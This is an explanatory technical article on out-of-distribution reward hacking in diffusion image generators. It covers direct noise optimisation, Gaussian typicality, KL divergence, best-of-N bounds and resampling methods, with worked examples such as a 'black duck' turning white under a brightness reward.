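# Out-of-distribution reward hacking in generative models: how optimised samples leave the pretrained distribution, how to detect it and how to prevent it

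## Background: generators, rewards and what it means to leave a distribution

A generative model is a program that has learned from examples to produce new images, texts or molecules. To optimise its output, someone picks a score, called the reward, and adjusts the model or its random input until the output scores highly. Out-of-distribution reward hacking occurs when the original model would almost never have produced the high-scoring output, and the output lacks the quality the score was meant to measure. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) named the problem in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, a paper on image generators. Most of the evidence still comes from images.

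### From noise to image

A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise step by step. To train one, developers mix each training image with Gaussian noise (independent random numbers from the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), in proportions ranging from almost no noise to almost pure noise. A neural network receives the mixture and learns to predict the noise in it. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise and uses the network's predictions to remove it over T steps.

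Stable Diffusion, the family of open models used in most of the experiments, does all its denoising on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) trained an encoder that shrinks each side of an image by a fixed factor and a decoder that restores the image in a single pass. Stable Diffusion v1.5 uses a factor of 8, so a 512 × 512 colour picture (786,432 numbers) becomes a latent of 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers. The denoising network also receives the text prompt as input at every step.

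The most common sampler in this literature is DDIM, short for denoising diffusion implicit model. Write xₜ for the latent at step t, ε for the network's estimate of the noise in it, and αₜ for the share of the variance that comes from the image, which is near 0 when sampling starts and near 1 when it ends. *Lecture Notes in Probabilistic Diffusion Models* (2023) divides a DDIM step into three moves. The sampler estimates the finished latent, moves from that estimate part of the way back towards xₜ, and adds fresh Gaussian noise zₜ:

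x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − αₜ) · ε) / √αₜ

xₜ₋₁ = √αₜ₋₁ · x̂₀ + √(1 − αₜ₋₁ − σₜ²) · ε + σₜ · zₜ

The amount of fresh noise is σₜ = η · √((1 − αₜ₋₁)/(1 − αₜ)) · √(1 − αₜ/αₜ₋₁), where the user chooses η between 0 and 1. At η = 0 the sampler adds no fresh noise, so it is deterministic. The initial latent then determines the final image, as *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) points out. At η = 1 the sampler adds noise at every step, and DDIM is the same as DDPM, the older stochastic sampler.

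With either sampler, fixing the noise determines the sample. Tang and colleagues therefore treat the whole sampler as one function, the noise-to-sample map M, which turns a noise vector z into a sample M(z). For the deterministic sampler, z is the starting noise x_T, which has 16,384 components. For the stochastic sampler, z also includes all the zₜ, so it has roughly T times as many components, or about 820,000 at the 50 steps that Tang and colleagues use.

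If z is a fresh Gaussian draw, M(z) is a draw from the pretrained distribution. That distribution depends on the prompt and, to a lesser degree, on the sampler and its settings, since a real network with finitely many steps gives slightly different images at η = 0 and η = 1. Noise optimisation starts from a fresh z and changes it by gradient steps to raise the reward of M(z), keeping the network's weights frozen. After the first step, z is no longer a random draw, and the procedure does not guarantee that it still resembles one.

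### What the rewards measure

Four of the rewards that recur in the experiments are neural networks trained on human judgements. Three of them build on CLIP, which has one encoder for images and one for text, and places a picture and a matching description close together in the same vector space.

- Aesthetic Score: a small network that reads the CLIP embedding of an image and predicts how people would rate the image from 1 to 10.
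- HPSv2: a version of CLIP that Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, fine-tuned on 645,090 human choices between images for the same prompt.
- PickScore: a larger CLIP that Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, fine-tuned on the choices of people who were generating images for themselves in a web application.
- ImageReward: a model that Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, built on BLIP, another image-and-text network, and trained on about 137,000 expert comparisons.
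- Brightness: the average value of all pixels.
- Darkness: the negative of brightness.

HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward take the prompt as input. The other three rewards do not, so an image can gain Aesthetic Score or brightness while losing all connection with what the user asked for. To detect this, experimenters usually report a CLIP score next to the reward. *CLIPScore* (Hessel et al., 2021) defines it as 2.5 × max(cos, 0), where cos is the cosine similarity between the image and text embeddings. The factor of 2.5 only stretches the usual values over most of the range from 0 to 1. Some papers appear to leave it out. For example, the CLIP scores that Xu et al. give for six generators all lie between 0.20 and 0.28, which is the size of a raw cosine. The CLIP score is a fairly independent check on brightness, but a weaker one on Aesthetic Score, HPSv2 and PickScore, because they use the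 same kind of encoder and may share its weaknesses.

The learned rewards predict human preferences only roughly, even on ordinary images. Kirstain and colleagues tested several of them on choices that users had made between two images. PickScore matched the users' choices 70.5% of the time under a scoring rule that gives half credit for some ties, compared with 68.0% for human experts who had not written the prompts. An aesthetics predictor of the same type as Aesthetic Score reached 56.8%, the same as random guessing. They also noticed that PickScore sometimes scores the prettier image higher than the one more faithful to the prompt.

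*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) traces the origins of Aesthetic Score. The founder of LAION, a non-profit that publishes training data, built it alone and chose the architecture by looking at the results. About 60% of its training images came from one photography competition site. In the paper's audit, none of 4,968 abstract paintings reached a score of 6, while the street scenes of Edouard Cortès, among the best-scoring paintings, had a median of 7.09. Tang and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion v1.5 images score 5.37 on average, and that their noise optimisation raised the average to 8.59. Few real pictures score that high, so little human judgement supports the scores that optimised images reach.

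### Two kinds of reward hacking

Tang and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a sample can earn a reward it does not deserve. In the first, the optimised samples exploit a shortcut in the reward function but remain barely distinguishable from the pretrained model's usual output. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) describes something close to this. Models trained only on GenEval, an automatic check that a picture contains the requested objects, often produced simplified compositions without a background, which pass because the background does not count. Whether these pictures also fall outside the pretrained distribution depends on how often the original model would have drawn a bare object, so the two kinds differ in degree.

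In the second kind, out-of-distribution reward hacking, the sample leaves the pretrained distribution. Whether a sample has left depends on the prompt. A white duck is a normal picture, but the pretrained model would hardly ever produce one for the prompt "black duck".

Tang and colleagues attribute the damage to the generator, whose network makes large errors on noise unlike anything in its training. Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, instead attribute it to the reward model, which learned to judge ordinary images and becomes unreliable on strange ones. They argue that the two kinds of hacking occur together, because the optimiser finds shortcuts by leaving the distribution. That seems right for a learned reward such as Aesthetic Score, but it can't explain hacking of a brightness reward, because the average pixel value is as accurate for a white duck as for a black one. The brightness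 reward fails because the user also wanted the duck to be black, which the pretrained model supplied and the reward never measured. A definition based on rarity covers both cases, whichever component is at fault.

### Where Gaussian noise lies

It is hard to measure how rare an image is. Xu and colleagues note that latent diffusion models do not provide a likelihood for what they generate. The rarity of the noise is much easier to measure, because the noise distribution is known exactly.

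The squared length of a noise vector with n = 16,384 independent components is a sum of n squares, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it has mean 16,384 and standard deviation √(2n) ≈ 181. The length itself (the norm) is therefore about √16,384 = 128, with a standard deviation of about 181/(2 × 128) ≈ 0.7. Practically every draw has a norm between 125 and 131. The spread does not grow with the dimension. The stochastic sampler's roughly 820,000 numbers have a norm of about 905, also with a standard deviation of about 0.7.

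The Gaussian density is proportional to exp(−‖z‖²/2), so it is highest at the all-zero vector, where it exceeds the density at an ordinary draw by a factor of e⁸¹⁹², or about 10³⁵⁵⁸. In practice, though, no sample will land near zero, because the region around the origin has so little volume compared with the shell at radius 128. The probability of a norm below 120 is already less than 10⁻²⁸. Similarly, if a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of a thousand flips is all heads, but real sequences have around 600 heads because there are vastly more of those.

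The typical set is the region that holds nearly all the probability. It lies in a thin shell, but a vector can have the right length to be in that shell and still look nothing like a random draw. Tang and colleagues fed Stable Diffusion v1.5 two artificial noise vectors. The all-zero vector produced an image with nothing discernible in it. For the other, they drew a quarter of the components at random and repeated them four times. This vector has a norm close to 128, so it would pass a check of its length, but the image was still poor. These single examples don't measure how often atypical noise ruins an image, but they show why the statistical tests on z measure correlations between components as well as the norm.

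### Support and typicality

Tang and colleagues describe out-of-distribution samples as "no longer in the support of the pretrained distribution", and later papers often use similar words. The support of a distribution is the set of points every neighbourhood of which has positive probability. If the pretrained distribution means the distribution of the model's own outputs, and M is continuous, then no choice of noise can take a sample out of the support. The proof needs two lines:

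1. Take any noise vector z₀ and any open neighbourhood U of M(z₀). Because M is continuous, the noise vectors that M sends into U form an open set, and this set contains z₀.
2. The Gaussian density is positive everywhere, so that open set has positive probability. Hence U has positive probability too, and M(z₀) lies in the support.

Continuity is a mild requirement, because the DDIM sampler and the decoder are both finite chains of continuous operations. Tang and colleagues make a stronger assumption in their theory, that the gradient of the reward with respect to z changes smoothly.

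An optimised sample stays in the support of the model's outputs, but it can become atypical or leave the support of the training data, which is a different set. The neighbourhood of an atypical sample has positive probability, but that probability may be something like 10⁻²⁸, which no one could tell from zero by sampling. A toy model from Tang and colleagues illustrates the second case. They trained it on points spread evenly over a ring between radius 0.8 and radius 1.2, then optimised the noise for 1,000 steps towards the point (1.4, 1.4), which lies well outside the ring. Every sample ended up off the ring, and so outside the support of the training data. The samples were still in the support of the model's outputs, because the model had produced them from noise to which the Gaussian assigns a positive density.

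No one can write down the support of the training data for photographs, so typicality is the standard that matters in practice. We can test whether the noise is typical or whether the image is, and the results may differ. An extreme value in a component of z that the sampler barely uses makes the noise atypical but hardly changes the image. Conversely, suppose someone draws a billion noise vectors and keeps the one whose image has the highest reward. That vector was still drawn from the Gaussian and will most likely pass any general test of its noise, but its image may have a feature that the model produces once in a billion attempts.

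### KL divergence

Typicality concerns a single sample. To compare whole distributions, most of the work on this problem uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions p and q it is

KL(p‖q) = the average, over x drawn from p, of log(p(x)/q(x)).

It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Swapping p and q can change its value, and it is infinite if p gives positive probability to something that has zero probability under q.

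Kirstain and colleagues, for example, trained PickScore with a KL divergence as the loss. If a user preferred the first of two images, p = (1, 0), and the model predicted q = (0.7, 0.3), the divergence KL(p‖q) is log(1/0.7) ≈ 0.36 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the user had declared a tie, p = (0.5, 0.5), the same prediction would give about 0.09 nats. Swapping the arguments in the first case gives KL((0.7, 0.3)‖(1, 0)), which is infinite because (1, 0) assigns zero probability to an outcome that (0.7, 0.3) assigns 30%.

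For optimised images, p is the distribution of the optimiser's outputs over many random starts, and q is the pretrained distribution. A single finished image can't serve as p, because a distribution with all its probability on one point has infinite divergence from any continuous distribution.

A shift in Gaussian noise can produce a large KL divergence while barely changing the norm. Moving the mean of a standard Gaussian by a vector μ gives a KL divergence of ‖μ‖²/2 from the original. If an optimiser adds just 0.1 to each of the 16,384 components, the typical norm rises from 128 to 128.6, which is less than one standard deviation, but the KL divergence is 82 nats, a very large shift. Sending both noise distributions through the same map M cannot increase the divergence, so the divergence between the resulting image distributions is at most 82 nats. The exact value for images is intractable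 in such high dimensions, according to Zhai and colleagues, who penalise a surrogate instead.

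## How optimising the noise takes a sample out of distribution

Tang and colleagues call their procedure direct noise optimisation. They first described it in *Tuning-Free Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (2024), an early version of the paper they published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025.

### The algorithm

One run needs a prompt, a reward and a number of gradient steps.

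1. Draw z from the standard Gaussian.
2. Run the sampler to produce the image x = M(z).
3. Compute the reward r(x).
4. Compute the gradient of the reward with respect to z by backpropagating through the reward, the decoder and every denoising step.
5. Move z a short way along the gradient: z ← z + ℓ · ∇r(M(z)), where ℓ is the step size.
6. Go back to 2 until the gradient steps run out, then generate the final image from the last z.

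Backpropagation is the most computationally demanding part. By the chain rule, the gradient of the reward with respect to z is Jᵀ∇ₓr, where ∇ₓr lists how the reward responds to each pixel and J, the Jacobian of M, lists how each pixel responds to each component of z. Computing it requires the intermediate results of every network layer. A 50-step sampler runs the network at least 50 times, so storing all these results would exceed a graphics card's memory. Gradient checkpointing avoids this by storing only the latent at each denoising step and recomputing the other results one step at a time during the backward pass. This adds roughly one extra run of the sampler per gradient step.

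With checkpointing, Tang and colleagues optimise a Stable Diffusion v1.5 image in about 15 GB of memory and reach high rewards in three to five minutes. Using fewer denoising steps reduces the computation in each gradient step. In one minute, a 20-step sampler reached an average Aesthetic Score of 6.77, against 5.75 for a 50-step sampler. *D-Flow* (Ben-Hamu, Puny and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to deterministic samplers and also runs longer to save memory. It usually takes 5 to 15 minutes for a small picture and can take 30 to 40 minutes with a large text-to-image model.

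### What the theorem guarantees

Write pₜ for the distribution of images after t gradient steps, over all the random starting points, and zₜ for the noise at that stage. Theorem 1 of Tang and colleagues assumes that the reward is an L-smooth function of the noise, which means that its gradients at two noise vectors never differ by more than L times the distance between the vectors. Under that assumption,

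average reward under pₜ₊₁ ≥ average reward under pₜ + (ℓ − ℓ²L/2) · average of ‖∇r(M(zₜ))‖².

The bracket is positive whenever ℓ is between 0 and 2/L, so the expected reward rises at every step unless the gradient is already zero for almost every starting point. The guaranteed gain is largest at ℓ = 1/L, where the bracket equals 1/(2L).

The proof uses the standard fact that, after a move of length d, an L-smooth function lies at most Ld²/2 below its linear approximation at the starting point. A gradient step has length ℓ‖∇r‖ and raises the linear approximation by ℓ‖∇r‖², so the change in reward is at least ℓ‖∇r‖² − ℓ²L‖∇r‖²/2. Averaging this inequality over the starting points gives the theorem. Since the inequality holds before averaging, the reward also never falls in any individual run.

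The experiments depart somewhat from these conditions because they use Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each component, whereas the theorem assumes plain gradient ascent. L may also be large, since Zhai and colleagues show that tiny changes to the initial noise can give markedly different images for the same prompt. A large L allows only very small steps. Neither point matters much in practice, because users can watch the reward and lower the step size if it falls.

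The more serious limitation is that the theorem doesn't bound how far z moves, or in what direction. Suppose the reward were linear in the noise. Then L would be 0, any step size would satisfy the theorem, and every step would push z in the same direction. The component of a fresh Gaussian draw in that direction is a standard normal number, almost always between −4 and 4. If the ascent raises z's component from 0 to 20, the reward increases as the theorem guarantees, but the chance of drawing a component that large is about 3 × 10⁻⁸⁹.

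### The ring, and where the ascent stops

For the toy model of the ring, it is possible to calculate how much reward a sample gains by leaving the distribution. The reward is minus the squared distance to the target:

r(x) = −(x₁ − 1.4)² − (x₂ − 1.4)².

The worst point on the ring is 3.18 from the target and has a reward of −10.1. The best is (0.85, 0.85) on the outer edge, 0.78 from the target, with a reward of −0.61. A sample that starts at the worst point can gain about 9.5 while staying in the distribution, and only another 0.61 by leaving it. A user who stopped early enough could have gained most of the reward and kept the samples on the ring, but Tang and colleagues ran the optimisation for 1,000 steps. Their noise indicator P(z) falls towards zero when z has a mean or correlations that a Gaussian draw would almost never have. It was near zero for the resulting samples off the ring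 and high for the original samples on it.

The generator dampens such moves. A small gradient step changes the image by about ℓ · JJᵀ∇ₓr, which is the reward gradient filtered by JJᵀ and scaled by ℓ. Ben-Hamu and colleagues derived J for a perfectly trained model with a deterministic sampler. Each denoising step contributes a factor containing the covariance of the training samples that could have produced the current noisy latent. These factors preserve the reward gradient in directions where the data vary and shrink it in the others. At the outer edge of the ring, the data vary along the edge but hardly at all outwards, so a sample moves along the edge much more easily than across it.

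They also demonstrate the effect on photographs. They gave an ImageNet model the class "bulbul", a kind of bird, and optimised the noise until the output matched 90% of the pixels of a target picture. The intermediate images showed different species of bulbul rather than blends of the starting picture and the target.

The filter shrinks movements but does not prevent them. Ben-Hamu and colleagues note that, under mild conditions, the exact deterministic sampler is an invertible map of the whole space, so exactly one noise vector produces any given point. This includes points off the ring, and enough gradient steps may find their noise vectors.

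The ascent stops when Jᵀ∇ₓr is zero. Tang and colleagues distinguish three ways in which this can happen:

- The reward gradient is zero. The image has reached a peak or a plateau of the reward, which may lie outside the distribution, as (1.4, 1.4) does.
- The Jacobian is zero. Changes in the noise no longer change the image, which often suggests that the image is at the boundary of the distribution's support.
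- The reward gradient is orthogonal to every direction in which the noise can move the image. Their example is a model of the line segment from (−1, 0) to (1, 0), with height as the reward. The gradient points straight up, but the noise can only move a sample along the segment.

A zero Jacobian or exact orthogonality would keep samples in the distribution, but trained networks only approximate either condition. If the line model has even a slight vertical response to the noise, gradient ascent can use it to increase the reward. Adam weakens the protection further because it turns small gradients into steps of ordinary size.

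Stable Diffusion has one exact restriction of this kind. The decoder makes the picture from a latent of 16,384 numbers, so at any image the noise can move the picture in at most 16,384 independent directions. The parts of the reward gradient in other directions have no effect. This rules out many of the fine pixel patterns that could fool a reward network if an optimiser changed the pixels directly, but the decoder can still produce white ducks.

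### Optimising the noise of every step

Most earlier work on noise optimisation used the deterministic sampler, so it optimised only the starting noise x_T. Tang and colleagues use the stochastic sampler and also optimise the noise it adds during sampling, which gives them about 50 times as many components to change.

They prove that the best attainable reward cannot be lower with the larger set. The argument is that the deterministic sampler is a special case of the stochastic one, in which the added noise is a fixed multiple of the network's own noise estimate ε:

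zₜ* = ε · (√(1 − αₜ₋₁) − √(1 − αₜ₋₁ − σₜ²)) / σₜ

Putting this zₜ* into the DDIM step at η = 1 gives exactly the step at η = 0. Any image that the deterministic sampler can make is therefore within reach of the stochastic one, and

max over x_T, z₁, …, z_T of r(M(x_T, z₁, …, z_T)) ≥ max over x_T alone of r(M(x_T, z₁*, …, z_T*)).

The inequality is correct but weak, because both sides are maxima over all noise vectors, however improbable. If the exact deterministic sampler can produce every latent, as Ben-Hamu and colleagues' argument implies, the two maxima are equal. The stochastic sampler's practical advantage must then be that the ascent reaches high rewards more easily.

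Tang and colleagues saw the reward rise faster with the stochastic sampler than with the deterministic one, both on a toy problem and on Aesthetic Score, and they attribute this to its finer control over generation. A change in the initial noise x_T passes through all 50 denoising steps, so it tends to affect the whole picture. Noise added near the end passes through only a few steps, so it can change a texture or a tint after the layout is set.

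Adam may also account for part of the speed. In these experiments it moves each component by up to roughly 0.01 per gradient step, whatever the size of the gradient. One step can therefore move the full noise vector by about 9, but the starting noise alone by only about 1.3. If the gradients keep their signs for 50 steps, each component shifts by about 0.5.

The same freedom lets an optimiser spread a large departure over many steps, so that it is small in each one. Suppose it adds 0.02 to every component. The mean of one step's 16,384 components has a standard deviation of 1/128, so that mean would be off by 2.6 standard deviations, which happens by chance about once in a hundred draws. The mean of all 820,000 components has a standard deviation of about 1/905, so the overall mean would be off by 18 standard deviations.

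### Errors in the denoiser and errors in the reward

Atypical noise is harmful because it gives networks inputs unlike those they were trained on. The denoiser receives the noise directly, and a learned reward receives the image the denoiser generates from it.

In *Norm-guided latent space exploration for text-to-image generation*, Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2023) tested the denoiser's sensitivity to the norm by rescaling noise vectors for Stable Diffusion without changing their direction. They evaluated the images by FID, a distance between the feature statistics of generated and real pictures, and by how often a classifier recognised the requested object. Both measures got worse as the norm moved away from 128 in either direction. The researchers' explanation is that the model was trained only on norms close to 128.

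Other experiments confirm that a correct norm is not sufficient. *Linear combinations of latents in generative models* (2024) shows that Stable Diffusion and a newer type of generator can both fail on noise with the most likely norm. *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (Hwang, Kim and Sung, 2025) gives an example with FLUX, another image generator, and the prompt "A car." The picture was visibly degraded when the noise's individual values followed the bell curve but its frequency spectrum did not match that of random noise, and clean when both matched.

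Generators differ in how much their outputs deteriorate when the noise deviates from a standard Gaussian. *Differentiable Gaussianization Layers for Inverse Problems Regularized by Deep Generative Models* (2021) found that Stable Diffusion's outputs deteriorated much more than those of two older image generators, Glow and StyleGAN2. Results on Stable Diffusion may therefore overstate the problem for other kinds of model.

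These experiments mostly produced bad pictures, whereas the optimised duck is a good picture of the wrong thing. The denoiser's training is a likely reason. In training, its input is always a mixture of image and patternless noise, so any pattern in the mixture must come from the image. If an optimiser puts a pattern into the noise, the network will tend to preserve it as picture content. For example, a slight tint across the whole latent can become a bright scene. This explanation is an inference from the training procedure and would need a direct test.

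Noise that looks typical can also produce a broken image. *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (2023) found noise vectors that led to distorted pictures even though their mean, standard deviation and histogram were ordinary. The vectors also passed the Shapiro–Wilk test, a standard check for a bell curve. They formed connected regions in the noise space, and random sampling sometimes landed in them. If a reward happens to give the distorted pictures high scores, an optimiser can move into such a region while the noise still looks normal.

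*Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao et al., 2024) warns that a learned reward fitted to a finite dataset may assign a high value outside that dataset even where the true reward is low. *Stein Diffusion Guidance* (2025) reports this problem in guided sampling, where a reward steers each denoising step. Without a correction to keep the samples near the model's distribution, the reward models gave inflated scores.

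Tang and colleagues found related evidence while testing a method for rewards with no usable gradient, such as the size of a picture after JPEG compression. They estimated ∇ₓr from the change in reward between slightly different images and backpropagated only through the sampler. One version of the method made these images by adding random noise to the finished picture, and the other by perturbing z and generating new pictures. To compare the two versions, they hid the gradient of Aesthetic Score and estimated it with each. The version that added noise to the picture performed poorly, which they attribute mainly to the score working only on images. Even a small step away from generated pictures seems to have made the score unreliable for estimating the gradient.

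Errors in the denoiser and errors in the reward make each other worse. A learned reward equals the true reward plus an error. This error is small and may have either sign on familiar images, but it is larger on unfamiliar ones, and gradient ascent on the reward moves towards images where it is positive. As z becomes less typical, the denoiser produces stranger images, the reward's errors grow, and the gradient depends more on those errors and less on quality. Zhai and colleagues found that the drift of noise optimisation, averaged over 45 animal prompts, grew substantially with the number of steps. This is consistent with the two kinds of error compounding, although steadily optimising an accurate reward could also make the drift grow.

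*Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion* (Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) derives a bound that separates the two sources for a generator trained to produce samples with a chosen reward value, on data that lie in a low-dimensional subspace. The true reward falls short of the chosen value by at most the sum of three terms: the error of the learned reward, the generator's error within the subspace, and the loss from samples that leave it. The first term shrinks in proportion to √(log n / n), where n is the number of labelled examples, but it grows when the generated samples vary in directions that those examples barely cover. Additional labels therefore help least in the regions an optimiser is most likely to reach. No comparable bound seems to exist for noise optimisation, where the search selects noise vectors for which these errors raise the score.

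### The black duck and the choice of reward

The brightness reward has no extrapolation error, so it shows what happens when a reward is exact but incomplete. Tang and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion v1.5 the prompt "black duck" and ran 50 gradient steps on brightness. P(z) fell gradually and was near zero by about step 20, when the picture looked more like a blue duck than a black one. By step 50 the duck was white. In this run, someone watching P(z) could have seen that the noise was clearly atypical and stopped before the duck turned white.

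They also tested the effect beyond this single run. They combined "black" with randomly chosen animals and optimised brightness, then combined "white" with animals and optimised darkness. They chose these pairs because the reward contradicts the prompt and the animal's colour makes a failure easy to see. Averaged over 1,000 random seeds, P(z) and the CLIP score moved together.

When the reward contradicts the prompt, the failure comes early because the picture can only get so much brighter while still matching the prompt. Suppose that a black duck with a pixel value of 0.1 fills 30% of the picture, on a background of 0.5, so the average brightness is 0.38. Turning the background pure white raises the average to 0.73, and any further gain has to come from brightening the duck. But the reward gradient pushes the duck and the background towards white equally from the first step, because every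 pixel has the same weight in the average. The gradient stays above zero until the pixels reach their maximum value, so the reward provides no stopping point before the picture is completely white.

When Tang and colleagues optimised Aesthetic Score for the same "black duck" prompt, P(z) fell much less and the picture was less likely to leave the distribution. They attribute this mainly to the score penalising out-of-distribution samples. A picture with nothing recognisable in it gets a low score, so the gradient partly pulls the sample back towards ordinary pictures. The picture's score can also rise without the duck becoming less black.

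The protection is only partial. In their larger experiments, optimising Aesthetic Score without a penalty on the noise lowered the held-out HPSv2 and PickScore scores. Aesthetic Score also doesn't measure whether an image matches its prompt. When Zhai and colleagues asked for an image of a fly and optimised Aesthetic Score, they got a high-scoring picture that did not show a fly.

Aesthetic Score also doesn't reliably penalise damage to part of a picture. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) collected 202 pairs of images, each pair generated from the same prompt. People had judged one image in each pair free of artifacts and the other flawed, with artifacts such as duplicated limbs and bent tennis rackets. Aesthetic Score ranked the clean image higher in only 84 pairs. Guessing would give about 101, with a standard deviation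 of 7, so the score slightly favoured the damaged images. HPSv2 chose correctly in 108 pairs and ImageReward in 133. Optimising Aesthetic Score therefore discourages making a duck unrecognisable, but hardly discourages giving it a third leg.

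## Choosing an optimisation method by how far it can move the output

Noise optimisation puts no limit on how far a sample can move from the pretrained distribution, but some other ways of raising a reward do. The limit is easy to prove for the simplest of these, best-of-N sampling.

### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling draws N independent images for the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. It can't make any event more than N times as likely as it was under the pretrained model:

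1. Take any event A, such as "the duck is white", and let p(A) be its probability in a single draw.
2. The winner is one of the N draws, so A can hold for the winner only if it holds for at least one draw.
3. The probability that A holds for at least one of N draws is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, which is N · p(A).

The proof doesn't depend on the reward, so the cap holds even if the reward is full of errors. If the model draws a white duck for "black duck" once in 10,000 attempts, best-of-50 will return one at most 0.5% of the time, even if the reward is brightness. The cap also applies to the noise. A norm below 120 has a probability of less than 10⁻²⁸ in one draw, so its probability in the winner of 50 is less than 5 × 10⁻²⁷.

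The KL divergence takes one more step. Let F be the fraction of ordinary images that score lower than image x. If the reward never produces ties, best-of-N multiplies the density of x by N · F^(N−1), because any of the N draws could be x and the other N − 1 must all score lower. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winners:

KL = log N + (N − 1) · average of log F.

For an ordinary draw, F is uniform between 0 and 1. For the winner, it is the largest of N uniform numbers, and the average of its logarithm is −1/N. Therefore

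KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

At N = 50 this is 3.91 − 0.98 ≈ 2.9 nats, and at N = 1,000 it is only 5.9. N would have to be about 10³⁶ to reach the 82 nats that come from adding 0.1 to every component of the starting noise.

Many papers on language models treated this formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound for models with finitely many outputs. In their example of a model with two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. They note that Mroueh later extended the bound to continuous outputs such as images. A diffusion model almost never draws the same image twice, so the formula should be nearly exact unless the reward gives many images the same score.

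Best-of-N can still pick the image that best exploits the reward model. Suppose one in 1,000 of the pretrained model's images has a defect that the reward model scores above everything else. Best-of-50 will return a defective image 4.9% of the time, and best-of-1,000 63% of the time. This is reward hacking, even though the defective images are within the pretrained distribution.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) bounds how far best-of-N falls short of a better policy, measured by how often its outputs win comparisons under the true reward. One term of the bound grows in proportion to N · ε · log(1/ε), where ε is the reward model's error. The other term shrinks as N grows, because a larger sample can include rarer good outputs. If the reward model is inaccurate, drawing more images may therefore improve the result at first and then make it worse.

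Selecting less strictly by reward can reduce the harm from an inaccurate reward model. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyses a version of best-of-N that picks one of the N samples, each with probability proportional to exp(β · reward). At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows it approaches ordinary best-of-N. By the paper's bounds, an intermediate β is better when the reward model is inaccurate, while ordinary best-of-N is better when it is exact.

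### Searches that overfit their verifier

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the reward a verifier and overfitting to it "verifier hacking". In one experiment, they generated pictures of ImageNet classes and kept those that a classifier assigned most strongly to the requested class. A second classifier also recognised the selected pictures more confidently, but the pictures became more alike as the search grew.

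The N-fold cap allows this loss of variety because it limits only how much more common an image can become, not how much rarer. For an image with the median reward, F is 0.5, so best-of-50 multiplies its density by 50 × 0.5⁴⁹, making it about 10¹³ times less likely.

They then ran best-of-N with FLUX.1-dev on 200 text prompts, with enough compute for about 96 candidates per prompt. The verifier was either one of three rewards or an ensemble that picked the image with the best average rank across all three. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a multimodal language model, graded the results from 0 to 100 on criteria such as how accurately they followed the prompt and their visual quality.

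| Verifier used in the search | Aesthetic Score | CLIP score | ImageReward | Language model's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.3 |
| Aesthetic Score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.0 |
| CLIP score | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.2 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.1 |
| Ensemble | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.2 |

Searching on Aesthetic Score slightly lowered the CLIP score, and searching on the CLIP score lowered Aesthetic Score. The overall grade rose in both cases, so the search helped despite the overfitting. The ensemble had the highest grade, perhaps because an image that exploits one reward rarely ranks well on the other two.

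The damage was clearer on a benchmark that checks whether pictures contain what the prompt describes. Searching for images with high Aesthetic Scores lowered the benchmark's texture score from 0.63 to 0.58, while searching for images with high ImageReward scores raised it to 0.74.

Selecting from N candidates can make any image at most N times more likely, which is a reason to expect the selected images to stay within the learned distribution. With 96 candidates, the KL divergence is at most 3.6 nats. This is a stronger reason than the one Ma and colleagues give, which is that the search does not change the network. Noise optimisation doesn't change the network either, and it still turned a black duck white.

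Local search starts from one noise vector, generates images from several neighbours at a fixed distance, moves to the neighbour whose image scores highest, and repeats. In the ImageNet experiment, it preserved more variety than best-of-N, which the paper attributes to each run staying near its own starting point. However, the neighbours of a selected vector are not fresh Gaussian draws, so best-of-N's N-fold cap doesn't apply. With enough repetitions, local search becomes noise optimisation without gradients and could drift as far as the gradient-based version.

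### Resampling during generation

Best-of-N uses most of its computation on images it throws away. Particle methods try to discard the bad ones early. They run k samplers in parallel, each holding one unfinished latent called a particle, and periodically copy the promising particles over the others.

Most of these methods aim to sample from the tilted distribution

p*(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/α) / Z,

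where p is the pretrained distribution, α sets how strongly the reward counts, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This distribution gives the best possible trade-off between reward and drift. Substituting it into the definition of the KL divergence shows that, for any distribution q,

average reward under q − α · KL(q‖p) = α · log Z − α · KL(q‖p*).

The right-hand side is largest when q = p*, because the last term is zero only then. A smaller α gives more reward and more drift.

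Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, introduced a particle method called FK Steering. In their main image experiments, it works as follows:

1. Start four particles from fresh noise and denoise them with the pretrained model.
2. At set times, estimate the finished image from each particle and compute its reward.
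3. Draw four replacements from the current particles, with probabilities that grow exponentially with the highest reward each particle has reached so far.
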